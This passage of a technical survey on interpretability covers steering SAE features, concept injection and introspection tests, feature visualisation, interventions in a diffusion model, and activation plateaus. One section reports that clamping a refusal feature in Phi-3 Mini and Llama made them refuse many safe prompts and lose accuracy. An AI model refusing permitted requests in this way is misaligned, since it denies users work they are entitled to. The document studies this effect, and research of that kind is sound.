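| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea and only then coffee at 6 and 8, with faulty grammar at 8 |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

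The switch from baseball to soccer is weaker evidence than it looks. Ronge and colleagues show only one continuation for each setting, sampled with a fixed random seed. When several sports have similar probabilities, almost any small disturbance can change which one is sampled. The probability of "tennis" may have been rising steadily even though the model happened to sample "soccer". Measuring that probability at each coefficient, or sampling many continuations, would show whether the response is erratic. The robin answer is harder to dismiss because it stayed the same at three quite different strengths.

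A feature's label may be wrong even when steering appears to confirm it. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers steered it with a strength of −20, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink. Amplifying it on prompts about drinks might not have revealed the mistake, so a good test also needs prompts where the competing interpretations would lead to different results.

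Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers of the network. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. They did not measure this systematically, and part of the pattern may come from setting the steering strength in absolute units instead of relative to the activation's length. If activation length grows roughly in proportion to layer number, as it did in the Eiffel Tower experiment, a coefficient of 5 adds a vector as long as the activation in layer 5 but only a sixth as long in layer 30. To compare layers fairly, an experimenter has to add a vector that is the same fraction of the activation's length in each layer.

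The word "clamping" needs a definition, because Ronge and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their main text, they multiply the feature's current output by a coefficient and add the result, which would leave an inactive feature at zero. In their list of settings, the coefficient multiplies the feature's vector, which is ordinary steering. Only steering could bring up tennis after a prompt on which the tennis feature is inactive. A reader can't reproduce or interpret a strength of 5 without the formula, the layer and the scale.

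### The cost of amplifying refusal

The text can remain fluent while the model loses abilities that seem unrelated to the feature. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found this when trying to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to write instructions for a Molotov cocktail, clamped each one at 12, and kept the one that increased refusals most clearly on 250 test prompts. They applied the sparse autoencoder to the residual stream after the sixth layer and added its reconstruction error back, so that error cannot explain the lost abilities.

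They then measured refusals on Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and accuracy on three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions with four options), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and GSM8K (school math problems).

| Measure | No clamping | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
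| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping the feature made the model more likely to refuse both safe and unsafe prompts, but no better at telling them apart. The gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without clamping, 50 at a value of 10 and 28 at 12. The increase in refusals of unsafe prompts is therefore not enough to show that the feature does what its label describes.

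A saturated readout is a poor guide to clamp strength. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by only about 5 points, since the rate was already close to 100%. Over the same step, MMLU fell by 23 points and GSM8K by 34, with scores falling faster than at lower clamp values.

O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a test question, so refusals did not directly cause the lower test scores. Scores also fell on harmless subjects such as mathematics. On MMLU, the model had become much more likely to choose option C, whatever the question.

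To test whether the problem was specific to refusal, they amplified a feature that made the model talk about Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar trade-off. Clamping it at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

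O'Brien and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism. Interference between features is one possible explanation. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the amplified one, raising the amplified feature to 10 times its maximum can raise the other feature's reading by as much as that original maximum. An SAE with tens of thousands of features is likely to contain many such overlaps. Steering at an early layer may also have contributed, since Ronge and colleagues saw chaotic output when they steered early layers of a different model. Instructing the model to consider safety barely affected its MMLU score (68.0%), but raised refusals of unsafe prompts less than amplifying the feature did, to 69.5%.

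The number of steered positions can also matter. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues used a relatively strong intervention to push only the first token of the response towards refusal, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. The following tokens stayed in the region typical of refusals without further steering. They suggest this as a less intrusive alternative to steering every token, though a fair comparison would also have to account for effects on accuracy.

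### Asking a model whether something was injected

Most amplification experiments check whether the concept appears in the model's text. In concept injection, the experimenter steers the model with a vector for some concept and also asks whether it detects an injected "thought" and, if so, what the thought is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such trials on Anthropic's Claude models with control trials in which nothing was injected. The models sometimes identified the injection trials and named the concept.

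In one trial, the researchers injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and identified the concept. A steered model that keeps mentioning bridges could infer from its own sentences that it is being steered, but Claude reported the injection at the start of its answer, before the concept had influenced the text enough to reveal it. Some other models did this too, at lower rates. The paper cautions that the rest of what a model says about the experience may be made up.

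Detecting an injection and identifying its content are different tasks, so experimenters have to score them separately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this with two sets of instructions for the language model that grades the answers. Under the stricter set, the tested model has to report an injected thought about the right concept. If it says that it detects nothing and is just having its usual thoughts about the concept, the answer does not count. This excludes cases in which the vector has only made the model name the concept, as in the Golden Gate demonstration.

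Trials without an injection are essential because a model that always answers yes would appear to detect every injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report both detection and false-positive rates for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected concepts while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and asked about them later. By default, the model detected 0.3% of the injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that introspection by AI systems is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. If the document had just made the model more likely to say yes, both rates would have risen by similar amounts.

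Even when the model denied detecting an injection, its internal activations contained clear signs of detection. The researchers found these signs by applying the model's final readout to the residual stream at earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. The signs weakened in the last layers. Someone who read only the written answers under the default prompt would have concluded that the model had not detected the injection.

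It is less clear how well the model can identify the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much information the model's response carried about which of nine concepts they had injected, and found 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 bits with the helpful prompt. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the responses carried about a third of the available information with the helpful prompt. They argue that this rules out a reaction to generic noise, which would carry no information about the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) places the opposite emphasis in its title. In some of that paper's trials, the prompt tells the model that half of the trials are controls, which makes both answers plausible.

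A strong vector can change which answer a model prefers without giving it any information about the intervention, as when the amplified refusal feature made Phi-3 Mini choose option C. An injected vector might similarly bias a model toward "yes", which would be a simpler explanation for that answer, and control trials without a vector would not reveal the bias. An experimenter can check for it by injecting the same vectors at the same strength and asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

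## Images and texts produced by driving a feature to an extreme

Clamping and steering raise a feature's activation by intervening inside the network. An experimenter can also change the input to make the feature as active as possible, then examine the resulting input. Researchers call this activation maximisation or, when the input is an image, feature visualisation.

### From noise to a picture

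The experimenter usually starts with random noise and improves it in small steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for each step, which in simplified notation is

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and η is the step size. The weights stay fixed, and every pixel moves a little in the direction that raises the activation. The search finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image can produce a different picture.

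An image made to maximise a feature's activation without constraints is often unreadable. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) shows one that a classifier labels "bell pepper" although a person can't recognise anything in it. Such images can also mislead. For example, if a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, each between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is 0. A pixel with a weight of 0.001 is then as bright as one with a weight of 5, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

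Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, describe two common remedies. One is to shift, rescale or rotate the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The other is to adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise. Such constraints make the picture easier to read, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases. A picture may look natural partly because of the constraints used to produce it.

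### Minimisation and maximally tense images

The same search can also produce an image that minimises the unit's activation. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, give two reasons to doubt that such images show what inhibits a feature. First, later layers receive only the value after the ReLU, so a strongly inhibited unit has the same effect on them as one just below zero. Second, the minimising images often make no sense to people. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier, they look like the maximising images with the colours reversed, so that orange above black becomes black above orange. In late layers the two sets seem unrelated. People in a small experiment could learn to predict one set from the other in the first layer but not in later ones.

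Inhibition matters to the network when something else is exciting the unit at the same time. Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for maximally tense images, which do both. They estimate how much each activation hᵢ in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's value f,

sᵢ = hᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ,

and add up the positive contributions (E⁺) and the sizes of the negative ones (E⁻) separately. The feature's value before the ReLU is then roughly E⁺ − E⁻. Suppose one image gives 0.1 and 0.2, and another gives 5.0 and 5.1. Both leave the unit at −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, but only in the second image does inhibition prevent a strong response.

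The method depends on the contributions adding up to the feature's value. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for 20 class logits in several models and found that the sum correlated almost perfectly with the value for most layers, but poorly for pixels. They chose tense images by taking those that left the feature slightly below zero and ranking them by the total size of their contributions. They then ran activation maximisation twice for each image, once towards the positive contributions and once towards the negative ones, to get separate pictures of what excites the feature and what inhibits it.

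One of their examples is a unit that responds to curves. Some of its tense images contain a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, and a heatmap can show both locations. In others, excitation and inhibition come from the same spot, and only the separate pictures can distinguish them. The patches that Hesse and colleagues pasted into photographs created a similar tension, because they had chosen photographs that already activated the unit strongly.

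Superposition can produce misleading cases. An unrelated feature that overlaps with the tested one excites the unit by interference, and the network may have learned negative weights to cancel this excitation. The positive and negative sums will then both be large even though nothing in the image is relevant to the tested feature. Ablating the inhibiting activations would not show whether the image contains anything relevant, because the unit would switch on either way.

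### Fluent dreaming

Text needs a different search, because there is no token halfway between "dog" and "cat" and so no small step to take. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, use the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for each token. Their program swaps one token at a time, runs the new prompts through the model and keeps the best. Since maximising activation alone produces gibberish, they score each prompt t by

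f(t) − λ × (average loss over the prompt's tokens),

where f(t) is the activation and the loss is lower the better a language model predicts the text. A larger λ favours more fluent prompts. No single value suits every feature, so the program searches with eight values at once and reports the best prompts at each level of fluency.

The goal of one test on Pythia-12B was to make "dog" the most likely next token without using that word in the prompt. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" put "dog" ahead of the next-best token by 0.97 logits. The prompt's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 91, within the normal range for short pieces of the model's training text. The largest lead, 4.62 logits, came from a string of word fragments and punctuation with a perplexity of 18,840.

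The search can find triggers that rarely appear in ordinary text. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", but also to the misspelling "exmaple" and to unnatural combinations such as "ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues conclude that the neuron probably detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. This pattern holds only for activations above about 5, and many unrelated prompts produced lower ones. Over 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run that reached only 2.4 could easily have missed what the neuron responds to most strongly.

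De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, train a language model to write texts that activate a given feature, which avoids a new search for every feature. They start with a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, give it a direction in the residual stream, and reward it when its text produces an activation in the original model that points in nearly the same direction. For 89% of 512 SAE features not seen in training, at least one of eight generated texts activated the feature. For about 30%, the best text did so more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The texts were about as fluent as ordinary passages.

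Anyone can run the original model on such a text to check that it activates the feature, but this doesn't show what else would activate it. Descriptions that another language model wrote from the generated texts covered only 38% of the ordinary passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of the generated texts, since the training rewards only the single best match. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 texts worked. The search failed for 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of features about topics, so a failed search doesn't mean that a feature is meaningless.

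### Whether the pictures help people

If a picture shows what causes a unit to respond, it should help people predict how the unit responds when part of a photograph is hidden. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested this with units from InceptionV1. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a grey or coloured square over a different area, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. All participants except a control group also saw nine reference images for the unit.

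With synthetic reference images, participants chose correctly 68% of the time (67% in the paper's results section). Guessing would give 50%, but the group without reference images scored 60%, so the synthetic images added only about 8 percentage points. Natural photographs that strongly activated the unit worked about as well, as did a mixture of both kinds and photographs with everything but the key area blurred (all 66% to 67%). Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

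This result is disappointing for feature visualisation, which is supposed to separate causes that appear together in photographs. Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear with dogs' faces. The test may have hidden some of this advantage, since a 90 × 90 pixel square can easily cover an eye and much of the face at once. Even so, the result does not support the claim that synthetic images explain units better than photographs do.

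A good score in such a test can also be misleading. In an earlier type of test, participants see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely activate it, then decide which of two new images belongs with the first group. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about it. Participants had scored 83% for a ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer in the original test. With the replacement images they still scored 60.0% and 53.6%, probably because they could rule out the answer that resembled the barely activating images. The transformer's original score is further above its new baseline than the ResNet's is, although the ResNet's is higher when both are measured from 50%.

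Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in their own words. Each participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell from the results how much the synthetic image helped. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. Of six vision transformers, they were most confident about DINOv2 (3.68 out of 5 on average), but they were worst at locating its features and agreed least on what they meant.

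### When a picture misrepresents the unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations display almost anything, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network handles ordinary photographs almost as before. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Bareeva and colleagues later achieved a similar effect without altering the network's architecture, and proposed a defence that recovers the feature's real meaning. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work that manipulated which photographs activate a feature most strongly, so looking at those photographs is not a complete safeguard either.

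Another experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to most researchers because it used a network that nobody had tampered with. They visualised output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known class. For each class, they compared the activations that the visualisation produced in earlier layers with those from real photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for a real cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

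Some difference is expected in the earliest layers, because a synthetic picture can show the right object with unusual colours and textures. A difference is harder to explain this way in middle layers that respond to parts of objects. The network seems to reach the same output through different intermediate processing, so the picture is weak evidence about how it recognises real cats.

There is also a mathematical limit to what the extremes of a function can reveal. Take a unit that computes

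f(x₁, x₂) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂

from two pixels between 0 and 1. For any a between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1 at (1, 1) and the minimum is 0 at (0, 0). Two units with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1 therefore have identical maximising and minimising images. But when only the first pixel is bright, one responds with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem affects neural networks in general. Without further knowledge of the network, no method of reading the two images can guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

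The proof concerns guarantees and does not establish how often visualisations mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses.

### Turning features up and down in an image generator

To confirm a hypothesis about a feature, an experimenter can change the feature and see what happens to the output. This is especially convenient in a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in several steps, because the effect is visible in the picture. Judging the pictures fairly is difficult. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) compares optimised images, training images and steering results for each feature of a diffusion model, but evaluates them by eye because researchers have no accepted measure of interpretability.

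Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, instead asked annotators specific questions about pairs of pictures. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], which generates pictures in four steps and processes the prompt and the picture in two connected streams. They obtained its features with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. To intervene on a feature, they multiplied its value z by a factor α, which changed its contribution to the output from z d to αz d, where d is the feature's direction. An α above 1 amplifies the feature, an α between 0 and 1 weakens it, an α of 0 removes it, and a negative α inverts it.

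Most of the "suppression" experiments used values of α from −15 to −80, which do far more than remove the feature. At α = −30, the feature contributes 30 times its usual amount in the opposite direction. If multiplying a feature's value this way has no effect, the value may have been 0.

Annotators labelled ten experiments without knowing which intervention had produced each picture. Three annotators labelled the first five rows of the table, and one labelled the last five.

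| Experiment | Intervention and result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a cat | Prompt features for "cat" at −30 in the first two steps: cat gone in 72.2% | Same strength in the last two steps: 0% |
| Baseball bat | Related features ("batter", "glove") at −15: shape kept but identity lost in 87.5% | Features for the bat itself at −15: 27.1% |
| Dog into cat | Dog features at −20 and a cat-suppressing feature at −30: cat appears in 36.1% | Dog features alone at −60: 2.8%; suppressing feature alone at −60: 0% |
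| Ambiguous word "bat" | Baseball features at 100: baseball meaning in 70% | At 30: 33% |
| Left and right | "Right" at 10 and "left" at −10: red object moves to the right in 85% | "Left" alone at −10: 39%; signs reversed: 97.5% unchanged |
| Unusual colours | Red feature and three related ones at −80: requested colour in 82.1% | No intervention: 36.2%; red feature alone: 56.2% |
| Reflections | Layer-11 feature at −30: surface intact in 38 of the 44 images whose reflection weakened or vanished | Layer-12 feature: 18 of 48 |
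| Colour leakage | Red features at 30: blue object turns red in 25% | Surroundings turn red instead: 62.5% |
| Counting to five | Features for "three", "four", "five" and "seven" at 30: on average 4.33, 5.49, 6.44 and 8.05 objects | No intervention: 5.31 |
| "A room without a cat" | Features for emptiness at 30: cat absent in 12.5% | No intervention: 8.75%; cat features at −30: 100% |

The cat experiment is the best controlled of the ten, because both conditions used the same features at the same strength and differed only in timing. The result also fits the researchers' separate analysis of what determines a feature's value, in which the prompt's share fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last.

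The dog experiment is harder to interpret. The feature that seems to keep cats out of pictures of dogs had no effect on its own, but together with weaker suppression of the dog features it often produced a cat. Mazur and colleagues point out that the combined condition differed from the dog-only condition in both the extra feature and the strength of the suppression. The result is therefore good evidence that the extra feature contributes, but it doesn't show how much.

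Several results did not match the features' labels. Amplifying "five" when the prompt already asked for five objects raised the average to 6.44, further from five than before. Larger numerals always produced more objects, so the features seem to represent relative quantity but not exact numbers. The features for emptiness were active on the word "without", but amplifying them barely helped remove the cat. Someone who had looked only at the inputs that activate these features would probably have expected both interventions to work.

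### What makes such pictures usable as evidence

Each picture made with an intervention had a counterpart made without it, from the same prompt and the same random seed, which determines the initial noise. If the seeds differed, a cat might disappear or a house might move just because the noise was different. Interventions also need testing on several seeds, because their effects can depend on the seed. In a demonstration outside the ten blind experiments, suppressing red and amplifying blue turned a red apple blue on three of five seeds.

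Even with the same seed, the two pictures could also differ because of approximation error from the transcoder, which replaces the MLP during an intervention. As a check on this in the reflection experiment, two features of little importance in layer 11 were suppressed at the same strength as the tested feature, and all 85 pictures stayed unchanged.

The result can depend on the strength chosen. Mazur and colleagues tested a full series of strengths only for the pair of "left" and "right" features. At a strength of 3, the composition stayed the same in 98.8% of the pictures. At 10, the red object moved to the right in 85%. At 30, 59 of the 80 pictures were degraded beyond recognition, as were 74 at a strength of 100. The useful range was narrow, as it was for the Eiffel Tower feature. The other experiments used one or two strengths each, so it is unknown whether their results would differ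 at other strengths.

A strong intervention can also seem successful if the annotators' question is too narrow. When asked for a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate, the model in the colour experiment tended to draw it in red. One way of choosing which features to suppress together with the red one left only 0.8% of the objects red, but it destroyed the object in 75.8% of the pictures. This method would have looked best if annotators had been asked only whether the red was gone. The researchers' own choice of features destroyed the object in 13.8% of the pictures, and choosing the features most often active together with the red one destroyed it in 21.7%. These two methods did not differ significantly in how often they produced the requested colour (82.1% and 76.7%).

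Annotators who know which intervention should work may see what they expect, so Mazur and colleagues hid this information and fixed the questions and possible answers in advance. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. In the five experiments with three annotators, κ was between 0.71 and 0.80 for each pair of annotators. If chance agreement were 50%, this would correspond to agreeing on about 86% to 90% of the pictures.

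Even when annotators agree well, another judge may apply the labels differently. When a vision-language model answered the same questions, every comparison kept its direction, but some of the numbers changed a lot. The model classified the baseball bat as having kept its shape but lost its identity in 37.5% of the pictures, compared with 87.5% for the annotators. This was mainly because it still classified many of the stick-like objects as bats when the annotators no longer did. For a label like this, the order of the conditions is more reliable than the percentages.

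Before the blind tests, Mazur and colleagues had inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs of how features influence one another. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked, so the failures in the table are informative. But the tested features are not a random sample, so the successes can't be used to estimate how many features in the model would behave as neatly.

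The number of pictures can also overstate the amount of evidence. The colour experiment produced 240 pictures per method, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each. The features the researchers chose destroyed the object in about 33 of these pictures, and 30 of those came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate".

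## The shape of the response between no change and saturation

As an intervention on a language model grows stronger, the output often hardly changes at first, then changes sharply, then levels off. A weak intervention may fall entirely within the initial flat stretch and show no effect, even if the network uses the feature.

### Rotating an activation

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. To change only the direction, an experimenter can rotate the activation a towards a direction d:

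a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · u.

The vector u is the part of d that is perpendicular to a, rescaled to length 1. Because a and u are perpendicular, the squared length of a(θ) is |a|²(cos² θ + sin² θ) = |a|² at every angle. At 0° the activation is unchanged, at 90° it has no component along a, and at 180° it is −a. At each angle, the experimenter runs the later layers on a(θ) and measures how far the output, or the activation in a late layer, moves from its value at 0°.

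Steering strengths can be converted to rotation angles. Adding a perpendicular vector of length α to an activation a turns it by arctan(α/|a|) and also lengthens it. The best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was about half the activation's length, which is a turn of about 27° if the feature's direction was roughly perpendicular to the activation. At very high strengths, where the model's text collapses, the angle approaches 90°.

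### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used this method on the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They took ten-token passages of web text, changed the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the change. When they rotated real activations towards random directions, the divergence barely rose until about 40°. A 40° rotation is a large disturbance, moving the activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 times its length.

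They then started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so the two sets vary by the same amount in each direction. The same disturbances changed the output right away. The later layers are therefore largely insensitive to small changes in activations that the model actually produces, but not to small changes in general. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel presented this as an early result, and said it might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never produces.

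The KL divergence makes plateaus look flatter than they are. It has its minimum of 0 where the two distributions are identical, so for small changes in the logits it grows roughly with the square of the change. The curve therefore starts flat even if the layers respond in proportion to the change. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a step-like curve even when they changed the activations at the very end of the network, where no later layers could have flattened the response. They therefore preferred to measure the distance between activation vectors after the last layer. On this measure the curve starts with a gentle slope, but the response is still flatter around real activations than around artificial ones.

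Plateaus also appear between pairs of prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation along the straight line A + t(B − A), from its value A on one prompt (t = 0) to its value B on another (t = 1). They plotted how far the output had moved as a share of the total distance. The curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in". It was close to a straight line between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues infer that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and the last two in the same one, and that the regions follow differences in meaning.

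Their examples suggest that the regions may follow what the model is about to predict more than what the prompt means. In one of their "dissimilar" pairs, the prompts end in "call her" and "call him", which are close in meaning but lead to different predictions ("mom" and a full stop).

Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models the curves were almost straight. They became steeper in the middle as training went on, and were steeper in larger models. The network therefore learns plateaus during training rather than getting them from its architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Google's Gemma. A later experiment on Gemma-2-9B, described below, did find plateaus.

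### Where the plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and made the jump between them steeper. To see how a mild effect can accumulate, suppose each layer takes a point a fraction t of the way from A to B and moves it to 3t² − 2t³. The two ends and the midpoint stay where they are, but a point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. The slope at the midpoint grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer.

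To find which component causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLPs at their average over the whole path. The plateaus disappeared completely when the MLP outputs were held constant, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had almost the same curves as the original. The initial plateau thus has a different cause from the saturation at extreme steering strengths, which can result from rescaling alone. However, the version without LayerNorm was a retrained copy of a model that had it, so other parts may have learned to do some of what LayerNorm did.

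They also counted how many MLP neurons switched between positive and negative outputs at each step. These switches were more concentrated at the jump than elsewhere on the path.

### Sensitive directions and a better baseline

Heimersheim and Mendel had looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition. If a network computes with features that interfere with one another, it must suppress the interference, or errors will build up from layer to layer. A threshold such as ReLU(f − 0.2) could do this, since it outputs zero for any reading f below 0.2.

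The theory also predicts that some directions are more sensitive than others. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a random vector of length 1 changes the reading of a typical feature by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. A disturbance along the feature's own direction crosses the threshold of 0.2 at a length of 0.2, but a random disturbance typically has to be about 5.5 long. Heimersheim and Mendel didn't know the true feature directions, so they used the direction from one real activation to another, which should consist of a limited number of features. The output did change sooner along these directions than towards artificial activations.

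Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from the original activation a to a target b is b − a, so adding a multiple of it also removes part of a, and some of the effect may come from losing the original features. Using about 2 million tokens, they tested new directions, each the difference between two activations unrelated to a. These changed the output less than directions that included −a. Among the new directions, differences between real activations had barely more effect than differences between artificial ones.

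Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions. The rotation formula avoids that flaw, because u is orthogonal to a and rotating by a given angle removes the same share of a whichever direction is used. However, Heimersheim and Mendel had also seen the difference when they rotated activations, so the subtraction may not fully explain it.

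A measurement by Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) leaves the question open. In *Features that Make a Difference*, they computed how steeply GPT-2's loss changes at the starting point. From layer 3 on, the slope was larger along differences between real activations than along random directions, including random directions adjusted for covariance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee and Heimersheim's result, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, while they measured changes up to and beyond the typical distance between two activations.

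The conclusions about SAE features also depend on the baseline. All the SAE directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniformly random ones. But uniformly random directions are a weak baseline, because they mostly miss the directions in which real activations vary most. Compared with differences between artificial activations, SAE directions had more or less effect depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used per token. Directions from SAEs that used fewer features had stronger effects. SAE reconstruction errors also look less alarming against this better baseline, because at layer 6 they changed the predictions about as much as an equally long difference between artificial activations.

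### Activations assembled from SAE features

If a real activation were just a sum of SAE features, an experimenter should be able to build a new one by adding up chosen features. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small by replacing the active features of a real activation while keeping the original activation strengths. The replacements were arbitrary features, features active about as often as the originals, or features that also formed similar angles with the strongest feature.

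They first moved real activations towards these targets and recorded where the output changed fastest:

| Target | Distance at the steepest point | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Artificial activation from a normal distribution | 26.2 | 65% |
| Arbitrary SAE features | 25.7 | 55% |
| SAE features of similar frequency | 24.9 | 57% |
| SAE features of similar frequency and angles | 21.7 | 56% |

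Only the last recipe came close to real activations when judged by distance, and Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relationships between features matter. But the targets lay at different distances from the starting point. The three recipes are nearly the same when measured as a share of the way to the target, and arbitrary features do as well as matched ones. Much of the benefit of matching the angles therefore seems to come from placing the target at a realistic distance.

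The second experiment started from the assembled activations and moved towards random ones. None of the ways of assembling them produced plateaus as flat as those around real activations. The best one did about as well as a random draw from the normal distribution, and matching only the frequencies did worse. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference from real activations.

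When an experimenter clamps several SAE features to create a particular state, the combination may lie outside any plateau, even if the network uses each feature. The output may then be unusually sensitive to small details of the intervention.

### Mixtures of two directions

A sensitive direction might be a mixture of several features rather than a single feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests whether two candidate directions are more sensitive than mixtures of the two.

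They work mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They rotate an activation in layer 2 and measure how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short passages. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance exceeds a threshold. Some directions never cause as large a response as others, so a single threshold didn't work. Instead, for each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response to the less effective one, so that both directions reach it.

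To mix two directions, they make them perpendicular to the activation and to each other, and combine them as

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂.

At φ = 0° this is the first direction, at 90° the second, and at 45° an equal mixture of the two. Such mixtures can have a recognisable meaning. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an activation towards a mixture of "poverty" and "female", the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a homeless woman.

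They assume that the response to a change v in the activation has the form

R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p),

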